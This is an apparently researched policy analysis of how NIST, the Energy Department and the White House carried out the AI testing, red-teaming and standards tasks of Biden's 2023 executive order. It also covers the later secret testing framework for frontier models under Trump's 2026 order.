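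Poisoning tests are even harder because they require training the model again. SC Media reported that NIST had officially tested Dioptra on a server with four graphics chips. If each chip performed 10^15 operations per second, the four would need about 1,600 years to train a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations. A user could poison the training data of a small model, or only the fine-tuning data of a larger one, but would then have to guess how far the result applied to the full training run.

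Dioptra is therefore better suited to the kinds of AI that were common before chatbots than to dual-use foundation models. It still falls within clause (ii)(B), which called for testing environments for AI technologies in general, but NIST's response to the clause gave little direct help with the models that worried Biden most.

### The Energy Department's task

Biden assigned much of that more dangerous testing to the Secretary of Energy, in section 4.1(b). Besides planning the department's evaluation tools and testbeds, the Secretary had to implement the plan as far as the law and the available money allowed. The White House text made this task more specific than NIST's in several ways:

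- **Subjects.** The tools had to cover, at a minimum, whether AI could produce outputs that posed nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. Cyberattacks were not on the list by name, though some would count as threats to infrastructure.
- **Future models.** The tools had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could do. If today's best model already answers 95 of 100 test questions correctly, the test has little room to show how much better the next one is, so the department would need harder questions.
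- **Safeguards.** The department also had to develop "guardrails" to reduce the risks.
- **Limits.** It could do this work only to guard against the threats, and had to use existing solutions where possible.

The Energy Department was a sensible choice for this job because it runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. This division of work may help explain why ARIA dealt with recipes and travel plans, although clause (i)(C) had also named biosecurity as a subject for NIST.

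The public can check much less of this work than of NIST's. Biden did not require the Energy Department to publish its plan, and a detailed test of whether a model can help build a weapon could help someone who wanted to build one. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), agencies reported on 26 July 2024 that they had completed all of the order's 270-day actions on schedule, which would include the Energy Department's plan. But the department could have completed the plan without building any of the tools, because its duty to implement the plan depended on funding.

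### What was still running in 2026

The revocation of the order in January 2025 did not end these programmes, and most of their results came out after it.

| Programme | Public start | Results or full version | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST GenAI | April 2024 | Pilot results, March and June 2025 | Active |
| ARIA | May 2024 | Pilot report, November 2025 | Still listed by NIST in October |
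| Dioptra | 2021–22 | Version 1.0, July 2024 | Version 1.1.0, February |

GenAI is the most active of the three. It has expanded beyond text. In October 2026, NIST listed a new text challenge and one on image watermarks, with more image and audio challenges to come. PyPI's *recent updates for dioptra-platform* (2026) lists Dioptra version 1.1.0 on 19 February.

ARIA's position is less certain. NIST intended the pilot as a smaller trial before a first full evaluation, but has not published results from a full one. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) described ARIA as providing resources for organizations to evaluate their own systems, a more modest role than running the evaluations. After the pilot, Choong and Greene's *NIST AI Use Scenarios Library* proposed a library of test scenarios for particular industries. In July 2026 NIST also started AITE, which tests models on data hidden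 from their developers so that nobody can train a model on the answers.

The AI Safety Institute's successor now does the testing that comes closest to clause (i)(C). In the March presentation, NIST reported that this body assessed models for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and that it chaired a taskforce on the national security risks of AI. The taskforce's members included the Energy Department, Homeland Security, the defence department, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. So by 2026 NIST and the Energy Department were working together on the dangers Biden had named. But ABC News reported in November that the successor had stopped publishing its research, so outsiders may find the results hard to follow.

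## How far the 270-day deadline was met

The 270-day deadline for section 4.1(a) fell on Friday, 26 July 2024. NIST released its package that day, and the White House announced that agencies had finished all of their 270-day tasks on schedule. This was only partly true of NIST, whose guidelines on misuse were still a first draft open for public comment. Its two companion resources were final, and Dioptra was ready to download.

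### Where the time went

With the signing on 30 October 2023 as day 0, the main dates were these:

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 2 | The Commerce Department announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 21 December | 52 | NIST's request for information appears in the Federal Register |
| 17 January 2024 | 79 | NIST holds an online workshop on secure development |
| 2 February | 95 | The request for information closes |
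| 29 April | 182 | NIST publishes four drafts |
| 2 June | 216 | Comments on the four drafts close |
| 26 July | 270 | NIST releases three final documents, the draft of AI 800-1 and Dioptra |
| 9 September | 315 | Comments on AI 800-1 close |

NIST took 52 days to publish its questions for the public and allowed 43 days for answers. It then spent 87 days writing drafts, 34 taking comments on them and 54 revising them. These stages took exactly 270 days in total, so a delay in one would have meant shortening another to meet the deadline.

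In the request for information, NIST asked about the AI RMF companion, the evaluation initiative, the red-teaming guidelines, a report on AI-generated content and the plan for global standards. It listed 12 topics on red-teaming, including the order of steps in an exercise, the best mix of people for a red team, and whether small organizations could afford one.

NIST did not ask about clause (i)(B), the companion on secure software, because it was handling its cybersecurity tasks separately. According to its notice about the April drafts (NIST, 2024), the secure-software draft drew on the January workshop, and the other three drew on responses to NIST's request.

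Twelve trade groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the American Banking Association, thought 43 days was too short for comments and asked NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, for at least 60 more. They argued that the questions were complex and that NIST had posted them during the holidays. NIST seems to have refused, since the announcement of its request for comments still gives 2 February as the closing date.

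It is hard to see how NIST could have agreed to 60 more days. The request for information would have closed on 2 April, day 155. If every later stage had taken as long as it did, the final texts would have appeared on 24 September, day 330. To meet the deadline, NIST would have had to fit 175 days of drafting, comments and revision into 115.

The trade groups' complaint about haste had some merit. The Federal Register notice of the April drafts did not appear until 7 May, so anyone who relied on it had 26 days to comment on four documents.

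AI 800-1, the misuse guidelines, was not among those four. After leaving it out of the April round, NIST could have finished it by day 270 only by shortening or skipping public comment.

### An institute that section 4.1 does not mention

The draft came from the AI Safety Institute, which did not exist when Biden signed the order. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the institute on 1 November and wrote that the institute would "support the responsibilities assigned to the Department of Commerce" under the order.

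Giving the AI Safety Institute some of the work required no change to the order, because the institute was part of NIST and Biden had let Raimondo and NIST's director choose which staff would do the tasks.

The Department of Commerce planned for the U.S. AI Safety Institute to help write standards for testing AI models and keeping them safe and secure, work on ways to show that content came from AI, and give researchers somewhere to study new risks. Under that plan, the institute would have contributed to most of what NIST delivered. In its July announcement, however, NIST credited the institute with only one of the five products, AI 800-1.

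Other parts of NIST produced the rest. AI 600-1 grew out of the public working group on generative AI. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, was first author of both SP 800-218A and the original guide to Dioptra, a small sign that NIST had few people for this work.

The institute's late start probably explains the difference. Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, as its director on 7 February 2024, 100 days after the order. Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's work on the AI RMF, became its chief technology officer. The next day Raimondo announced a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations, whose tasks included helping with the red-teaming guidelines. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, joined as head of AI safety in mid-April.

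AI 800-1 would have had to come out on 29 April, with the other documents, to get the same 88 days of comment and revision. That would have left Kelly 82 days to hire people, agree on an approach and write it.

NIST had a head start on nearly everything it finished. Its generative AI working group was active before the order, and Dioptra dated from 2021. SP 800-218A is the best evidence that NIST could work quickly, going from a workshop to a final text in 191 days, but most of its tasks came unchanged from the existing Secure Software Development Framework. The AI Safety Institute, however, had no NIST framework on misuse to adapt, so it had to define the subject as well as decide what to recommend.

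### Money, staff and the House letter

The institute also began without a budget of its own. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) reported that in January 2024 four senators, two from each party, asked for $10 million to set it up. On 22 February, nearly five months into the fiscal year, six House members made the same request, according to Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million in the March 2024 spending package.

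More money came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to agencies' technology. Nihill and Alder (2024), in *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*, reported an award of $13.8 million on 23 July. The Commerce and Energy departments shared that sum, so the institute received only part of it. The award came three days before the deadline, too late to affect the July release.

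More money might have helped the institute hire, but it might not have produced a final AI 800-1 on time. Guidelines depend more on a few experts than on equipment, and a larger budget could not have recovered the 100 days that passed before Kelly's appointment. The lawmakers' letters are good evidence that the institute was short of money, but weaker evidence that the shortage caused it to miss the deadline.

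On 14 December 2023, the House Science Committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and several colleagues wrote to Locascio about a different concern. According to Nextgov/FCW's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023), they praised NIST's work on AI but worried that the institute might fund outside organizations whose research would not be transparent.

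This letter is mainly about oversight. It bears on capacity only indirectly, since an agency with enough specialists of its own has less need to pay outsiders. The letter was not an attack on the institute, because Lofgren also signed the February letter asking for more money. But having to explain its funding plans to Congress added to the demands on the new institute's time while it was still recruiting.

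### Published, final or adequate

"NIST met the deadline" can mean that NIST had published something for each clause by day 270. It can also mean that the work was final by then, or that the work did what the clause asked. The answers differ a good deal:

| Clause of 4.1(a) | Published by day 270? | Final by day 270? | Did what the clause asked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i)(A) Companion to the AI RMF | Yes, AI 600-1 | Yes | Yes |
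| (i)(B) Companion to the SSDF | Yes, SP 800-218A | Yes | Yes, though without separate advice for dual-use models |
| (i)(C) Evaluation initiative | Yes, GenAI and ARIA | Launched, with guidance and benchmarks still to come | Partly; neither programme tested cyber or biological capabilities |
| (ii), head: red-teaming guidelines | Draft only, AI 800-1 | No | Partly |
| (ii)(A) Guidelines on dual-use foundation models | Draft only, AI 800-1 | No | Partly; mainly deliberate misuse |
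| (ii)(B) Testing environments | Yes, Dioptra 1.0 | Yes | Partly; better suited to image classifiers than to chatbots |

By the deadline, NIST had published something for all six clauses. It had finished the work for three of them, or four if launching the evaluation initiative counts. Only the two companion resources were both finished and fairly complete responses to their clauses.

What counts as meeting the deadline depends partly on the verbs Biden used. Clause (i)(C) required NIST only to launch an initiative, which it had done by the end of May. Work in progress may be enough for (ii)(A). But clauses (i) and (ii) both open by telling NIST to "establish" guidelines, and publishing a draft does not establish them. A Commerce Department lawyer could therefore argue that NIST was late on only one instruction, the one at the start of clause (ii) to establish red-teaming guidelines.

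The wording supports that argument, but the instruction was important. It was the only place in section 4.1(a) where Biden asked for procedures to help developers test their models for danger, and companies were supposed to base their reports to the government on this part of NIST's work.

Whether NIST met the deadline is better judged by whether each product was final than by how good it was. NIST finished both companions and the testing software on time but was late with the red-teaming guidelines. It published the second draft of AI 800-1 on day 443, and that seems to have been the last. More time would probably have helped AI 800-1, which the institute improved between its first and second drafts. It would have done less for Dioptra, since NIST had designed it for image classifiers years earlier.

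### How the White House counted

The administration applied the most generous test, counting a draft as a completed action. Axios (2024), reporting the White House's announcement, included the institute's guidelines in its list of milestones and described them as released "for public comment", so their draft status was not hidden.

In October, on the order's first anniversary, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) again reported that agencies had completed every action due in the past year on schedule, more than one hundred in all. At that point NIST had published only the first of two drafts of AI 800-1. It published the second in January 2025 and described the text as responsive to section 4.1(a)(ii), which is hard to reconcile with the task having been completed the previous July.

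There was also a political reason to be generous in counting tasks as complete. Axios wrote in July 2024 that the order would be much harder for Trump to repeal if agencies completed most of its tasks before a possible Trump administration. He revoked it on the first day of his second term.

### Who checked the claim

In July, the White House (2024) wrote that agencies "reported that they completed" the 270-day actions, so the claim rested on the agencies' own accounts. It had used almost the same words on 29 April to announce the completion of the 180-day tasks (White House, 2024). FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments* attributed the July claim to the White House and noted that some details were not immediately public.

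Outside checks existed, but those best known did not cover NIST's finished work:

- **Stanford's tracker.** Its last status update came on day 232, too early to cover the July documents or the full version of Dioptra.
- **The Government Accountability Office (GAO).** In September 2024 Congress's auditors reported on the order's requirements for managing AI in government and hiring people with AI skills. They found that agencies had carried out all 13 that were due by the end of March. NIST's tasks in section 4.1(a) were not among them.
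- **Public comments on AI 800-1.** Groups such as MIRI and the Centre for the Governance of AI examined the draft closely. Their subject was whether the advice was right, and not whether NIST had delivered what Biden asked for by the day he set.

This gap does not matter much for NIST's tasks, because anyone can read the documents, check their dates and run the software. The public cannot check work that an agency did not have to publish, such as the Energy Department's testing plan.

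### Sixty days under order 14409

Trump set a shorter deadline for related work in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, which gave officials 60 days to create a way of testing the most advanced AI models before release. The Congressional Research Service noted that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, but also saw a shift from AI safety towards AI security, especially against cyberattacks.

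The text, in White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has two main tasks in section 3. One is a classified benchmarking process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above it. The other is a voluntary framework, under which a developer would

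1. ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a covered frontier model;
2. if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners"; and
3. choose those partners together with the government, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period of government access runs up to a covered model's release to partners, though news reports often describe it as running up to public release. If a company plans to give a model to a few banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government's access could begin on 1 September. Counting back from the public release would wrongly put the start on 2 October.

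Section 3(c) rules out using any of this as authority for a compulsory licence. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), an earlier version asked for 90 days of access, and the administration dropped it two weeks before the signing after companies complained of overregulation.

NIST's place is very different from the one it had in 2023:

| | Order 14110, section 4.1(a) | Order 14409, section 3 |
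|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 270 days | 60 days |
| Officials responsible | Secretary of Commerce | Secretaries of the Treasury, War (defence) and Homeland Security |
| NIST's role | Did the work | Consulted, through the Secretary of Commerce |
| Subject | Safety, security and trustworthiness of AI | Cyber capabilities of the most advanced models |
| Outside input | Open request, workshop and comment periods | Feedback from leading AI companies on a draft |
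| Public on the last day | Three final documents, a draft and software | Nothing |

Defense One listed NIST among the agencies that had 60 days to set up the classified process. The order gives NIST a smaller role, because the three secretaries do the work "in consultation with" several officials, including the Secretary of Commerce. Even that role may have been added late, since Defense One reported that the words "through the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology" were not in the initial draft.

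NIST had relevant experience. The Congressional Research Service noted earlier agreements in which Anthropic and OpenAI promised NIST access to major new models before and after release. But there was a reasonable case for giving the lead to others, since the NSA knows more about cyberattacks and already works with classified material. Keeping the tests secret also makes sense, because developers who saw the questions could train their models on the answers, and hackers might learn something from a detailed test of hacking skill.

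### What appeared by 1 August 2026, and since

The sixtieth day, 1 August 2026, was a Saturday. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the following Monday a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", but would not describe its contents or say who had seen it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) also reported an official's confirmation that the framework was final, without details.

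The next day White House staff briefed companies on the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reported that it covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. While the government has a model, the developer has to keep it in a high-security environment, limit which of its own employees can use it and log who does. Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models that were close to public release rather than early versions.

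Axios's sources said the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. If so, the document lacks its most important boundary, although the NSA may have set it in the classified threshold.

Only one of the three tests used for NIST's deadline gives a result for this framework. If the White House is right, the framework was final on time. It was not published, which Trump had not required, so only a small circle of people can judge whether it does what he asked. The shortcomings of AI 800-1 are easy to list because NIST posted the draft on its website and asked for comments, while an unpublished framework could have worse shortcomings without drawing criticism.

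The secrecy immediately drew criticism. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it "baffling" to have secret voluntary rules for such an important technology. Semafor reported an industry concern that companies outside the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor he expected the result to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach.

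The criticism continued into the autumn. On 9 September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. The next day, CBS News (2026) reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that it was still unpublished. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the administration announced a further executive order and an accord with the industry on 29 September. Two weeks later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still not public. Conner's list of unsettled questions included which models it covers, who may see it and whether a participating company can share a model with foreign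 governments.

There is also a dispute about whether the scheme is voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only". Section 3(c) is evidence against this, since it denies officials any authority to create a licence. But the Congressional Research Service reports that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. After seeing this, Anthropic's competitors may well think it safer to volunteer.

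Trump's new order has one advantage over Biden's 2023 order. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government benchmark able to show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold is a sturdier basis for reviewing models than the 2023 order. Biden asked NIST only to launch an initiative to create benchmarks, and by day 270 NIST had produced none for cyberattacks. Trump asked for the benchmark itself, in less than a quarter of the time. But because the benchmark is kept secret to protect it, a developer who was not at the August meeting may have no way to tell, while planning a model, whether the NSA is likely to count it as covered.

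## What was released on 26 July 2024, and why together

On 26 July 2024, 270 days after Biden signed the order, NIST announced everything it had ready at once, although the pieces answered two different sections of the order and came from different teams. NIST called them "5 Products" in the announcement but counted "four publications" on its web page about the order, since the fifth product, Dioptra, is software.

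On the same page NIST listed nine tasks of its own under the order. The release covered five of them:

| NIST's task | Section of the order | Days allowed | In the July release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion to the AI RMF | 4.1(a)(i)(A) | 270 | Yes, final |
| Companion to the SSDF | 4.1(a)(i)(B) | 270 | Yes, final |
| Evaluation initiative | 4.1(a)(i)(C) | 270 | No; already running |
| Red-teaming guidelines | 4.1(a)(ii) | 270 | Yes, as a draft on misuse |
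| Testing environments | 4.1(a)(ii)(B) | 270 | Yes, as software |
| Work with suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA | 4.4(b)(ii) | 180 | No; under way since February |
| Report on synthetic content | 4.5(a) | 240 | No; sent to the White House |
| Guidelines on differential privacy | 9(b) | 365 | No; draft out since December 2023 |
| Plan for global engagement on standards | 11(b)(i) | 270 | Yes, final |

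Differential privacy is a way of sharing information about a group while provably limiting what anyone can learn about any one member. Four of the five products respond to section 4.1, and the standards plan responds to section 11, which is about American leadership abroad.

### The plan for global engagement on standards

In section 11(b), Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to establish a plan for promoting AI standards around the world, in coordination with the Secretary of State. He suggested that the plan cover terminology, data handling, ways to verify that a system is trustworthy, and risk management.

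NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), numbered AI 100-5, uses "standard" in the strict sense of a document that a recognized body has approved by consensus. Private organizations run most standards work in the United States, and the government is one participant among many, so NIST could not plan to write the standards itself. Instead, it set goals and priorities that companies, universities, civil society groups and federal agencies could all adopt.

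NIST wanted standards that rest on sound science and are easy to adopt, that reflect the needs of people in many countries, and that come out of an open process. It also hoped the work would strengthen relations between countries. It then sorted possible subjects into three tiers, according to how badly people need a standard, how much international involvement would help, how urgent the matter is and how mature the science is:

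- **Urgent and ready.** This tier has eight subjects: terminology, methods of measurement, the origins of digital content, risk management, security and privacy, the sharing of information between developers and users, training data, and plans for responding to incidents.
- **Needed, but not yet ready.** NIST put the energy use of AI models here, along with shared test datasets and procedures for checking that a product meets a standard.
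- **Needed, but basic research comes first.** Examples are techniques for explaining a system's outputs, and ways of dividing decisions between people and machines.

The tiers are a matter of judgement, since NIST did not score the subjects, and some subjects in the top tier are only partly ready. For example, NIST thought a common definition of red-teaming would be useful very soon, but that red-teaming protocols might need more work before anyone could standardize them. It published this view on the same day as its draft on misuse. This is a fair reason for the draft to be vague about procedures, but not for it to be unfinished, because guidelines do not need the consensus that a standard does.

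The last part of the plan recommends actions, some of them for named agencies. It recommends, for instance, that NIST hold regular meetings of the government's standards experts and that the State Department help pay for training so that people in partner countries can join standards bodies. NIST set no dates, budgets or targets for these actions, so it would be hard to show that an agency had failed to "promote international collaboration".

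The plan is nonetheless a complete response to section 11(b)(i). Its top tier includes all four subjects Biden suggested. NIST also consulted widely, receiving more than 65 comments on standards in response to its request for information and 57 more on the April draft. Its editorial board approved the final text on 25 July, one day before the deadline.

The order also required a progress report to the president on priority actions within 180 days of the plan. The abstract of *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Tabassi and colleagues, 2024) instead described the next step as an implementation plan for what agencies would do over those 180 days. The 180th day was 22 January 2025, two days after Trump revoked the order, so if NIST had not already reported, it no longer had to.

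Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) issued a new edition of *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* that April, with what they called minor editorial updates. The new abstract no longer mentions Biden's order, which opened the 2024 version.

### Why the synthetic-content report was missing

NIST published four drafts in April 2024 and released final versions of three of them in July. The fourth, AI 100-4, covers synthetic content, which the order defines as images, video, audio or text that algorithms have generated or significantly modified.

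Biden had put this subject in section 4.5, with a schedule of its own:

1. Within 240 days, by 26 June 2024, the Secretary of Commerce had to send a report to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the national security adviser. It had to cover existing and possible techniques for tracing where content came from, labelling it, detecting it, and preventing AI from producing sexual images of children or of real people who had not consented.
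2. Within 180 days of that report, the Secretary had to develop guidance on the same subjects, in coordination with OMB.
3. Within 180 days of the guidance, OMB had to tell agencies how to label and authenticate their own content.

NIST had met its only deadline so far by sending the report to the White House. The order did not require NIST to publish it. On 26 July the White House listed the report as submitted. If NIST had submitted it on the last permitted day, the guidance would have been due by 23 December.

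The final version came out on 20 November, 33 days before that date. The order required a report and then guidance, and AI 100-4 probably served as both. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), the final text, opens by repeating almost word for word the subjects Biden listed for the report, and NIST called the document "guidance" when it released it. OMB's deadline would then have been 19 May 2025, but Trump revoked the order four months before that.

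AI 100-4 surveys techniques and gives few instructions. Suppose a news agency publishes a photograph of a flood. It can attach signed metadata, a separate record of when and how the picture was taken, and also hide a watermark in the pixels. If a website strips the metadata when somebody reposts the picture, the watermark may survive, so NIST suggests the two can work well together. But if somebody reposts the genuine photograph with a caption naming the wrong city, both checks will still show the picture is authentic. NIST warns that such techniques can create "a false sense of trust", and that most may be years away from wide use on phones.

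The schedule did not require NIST to publish AI 100-4 in July, but NIST could have revised this draft in the same 54 days as the other three from April. It may have chosen to wait because the guidance needed OMB's involvement, and the July documents did not.

Another explanation is that NIST had a better occasion in mind. The AI Safety Institute released the final report at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose ten members include Britain, Japan and the European Union. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, the release was meant to support the network's research on synthetic content, for which governments and foundations had pledged more than $11 million. The US AI Safety Institute's *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content A Call to Action*, published on 17 October,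 had already named synthetic content as a focus of the meeting.

### What Commerce and the White House added

The Commerce Department issued a longer version of NIST's announcement on the same day, adding work by two of its other agencies.

The Patent and Trademark Office updated its guidance on which AI inventions are eligible for a patent and added three worked examples. The update responded to section 5.2(c)(ii) of the order, which gave the office 270 days to issue further guidance on AI and intellectual property and suggested patent eligibility as a subject.

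The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on communications policy, had written a report for section 4.6 on the risks and benefits of models whose weights anyone can download. The Commerce Department said the report had been delivered to the White House and was "soon-to-be-published". Section 4.6 required only a report to the president, so the agency had met the requirement. The department had released the report to the public by October.

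The White House also published a fact sheet on the whole government's work. It announced that Apple had joined the voluntary commitments, bringing the number of companies to 16, and listed completed tasks from many departments. It puts NIST's draft on misuse and the two companions under safety and security, and the standards plan under American leadership abroad, next to a State Department guide to AI and human rights that NIST had helped to write. It lists testbeds from the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation but leaves out Dioptra. On the same day, the White House published a separate fact sheet on its National Standards Strategy. The strategy was one of the two documents that Biden had told Commerce to follow in writing the plan.

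Completing a task did not always mean publishing anything. FedScoop found that several of the finished 270-day tasks were not public that Friday:

| Task due on day 270 | Section | What Biden required | What the public could read on 26 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent guidance | 5.2(c)(ii) | Guidance | The guidance |
| Standards plan | 11(b)(i) | A plan | The plan |
| Report on open-weight models | 4.6 | A report to the president | Nothing until later |
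| Security reviews of federal data | 4.7(a) | Initial guidelines | Apparently nothing |
| National security memorandum | 4.8 | A proposal to the president | Nothing until October |

The memorandum contrasts most clearly with NIST's package. Section 4.8 told two of Biden's senior advisers to develop a *proposed* memorandum on AI in military and intelligence work and submit it to him within 270 days. A White House spokesperson confirmed to FedScoop that it had gone to the president. Biden issued it, with a classified annex, on 24 October 2024, 90 days after that deadline. He wrote in the first line of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that it fulfilled section 4.8.

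The staff work on the memorandum and NIST's misuse draft were both still proposals on day 270. Biden had asked for a proposed memorandum but for established guidelines, so only the memorandum was on time. NIST's draft was much more open. Anyone could read it and object before it was final, while 15 groups and individuals had to write to the administration about the memorandum without having seen it.

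The memorandum also made the AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact for companies that volunteered their most advanced models for testing. The tests would cover subjects including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems acting on their own. The memorandum left nuclear risks to the Energy Department.

### Why NIST announced everything together

The simplest explanation for the joint release is that all five products were due on the same day, 270 days after the executive order. NIST and Commerce both mentioned the 270 days in their headlines.

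Much of the work also had a common history. NIST's December 2023 request for information covered most of the documents' subjects. In April 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the four drafts together, and NIST invited comments on them through a single request. It would have been natural to release the documents together again.

The July deadline decided what went into the package, and the common history only made it easier to assemble. NIST left out AI 100-4, which had a different deadline, even though it went through the same stages as the others, as Inside Government Contracts' *November 2024 Developments Under President Biden's AI Executive Order* (2024) also notes. NIST included Dioptra, which had the July deadline, even though it was not in the April set and the December request did not cover testing environments.

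Despite the shared deadline, NIST could have issued five separate notices on 26 July. It had handled an earlier task separately, publishing its draft guidelines on differential privacy alone on 11 December 2023, almost 11 months before they were due.

The administration may also have wanted publicity, or to look as if it had finished. Nobody involved gave this as a reason, but there is some evidence for it. FedScoop observed that the White House's announcement highlighted the work of Vice President Kamala Harris, by then the presumptive Democratic nominee for president. Commerce also included the report on open-weight models, which was of no use to readers that day but made the list of completed tasks longer. And NIST did sometimes choose a release date to suit an event, as it did with AI 100-4 and the November meeting.

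The evidence against publicity as the main motive is stronger. Biden had set the date nine months earlier, when nobody could have known where the campaign would stand. NIST's announcement mentioned its one unfinished document, the misuse draft, right after the headline, and then described the two new products before the three final ones. NIST would have been unlikely to do this if it had mainly wanted to look finished. It is more plausible that the White House had this motive, since it claimed that every 270-day action was complete. A wish for good publicity probably affected how the government presented the work more than what NIST put into the package.

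### What the single announcement obscures

NIST made it clear that AI 800-1 was a draft, but other differences between the products are much harder to see.

A small software company could start using SP 800-218A and AI 600-1 at once. AI 800-1 was still a draft, so any testing the company built around it would have to be revised six months later, when the second draft came out. Dioptra would be useful only if the company had a programmer and a model to attack. AI 100-5 is a plan for the United States' part in international standards work, and it would give the company almost nothing to do unless it wanted to join a standards committee. NIST nonetheless called all four texts "guidance documents".

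A reader of NIST's announcement would have had trouble tracing each product back to Biden's instructions. NIST cited a section of the order only for Dioptra. It did not indicate that the standards plan came from section 11, where the partner was the State Department, rather than section 4.1, where the partners were the Energy Department and Homeland Security. The reader could easily have taken all five products as a response to a single instruction on AI safety, and counted the plan as evidence that NIST had fulfilled section 4.1.

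The announcement also names only one team, the AI Safety Institute. The standards plan came from NIST's AI Innovation Lab, which Tabassi had presented in June as a separate body from the institute. Three of the plan's four authors, Jesse Dunietz, Elham Tabassi and Kamie Roberts, also contributed to AI 100-4, so the plan's authorship overlapped more with that report, which NIST left out, than with the misuse draft that NIST led with.

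NIST's summary described the draft of AI 800-1 as dealing with risks from "generative AI and dual-use foundation models", but the draft covers only dual-use foundation models. The wording may be left over from an earlier plan. The April version of NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) referred readers to forthcoming guidelines on "Evaluating and Red-Teaming" both generative AI and dual-use models, with a footnote reading only "TBA". The final version refers to AI 800-1 instead. If the forthcoming guidelines and AI 800-1 were the same project, NIST first planned something closer to what clause (ii) asked for, and narrowed it to misuse between April and July.

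NIST also described dual-use foundation models as AI systems "that can be used for either beneficial or harmful purposes", leaving out the serious risk that the order's definition requires. That description would cover even a translation program, since a fraudster could use one to write to victims abroad.
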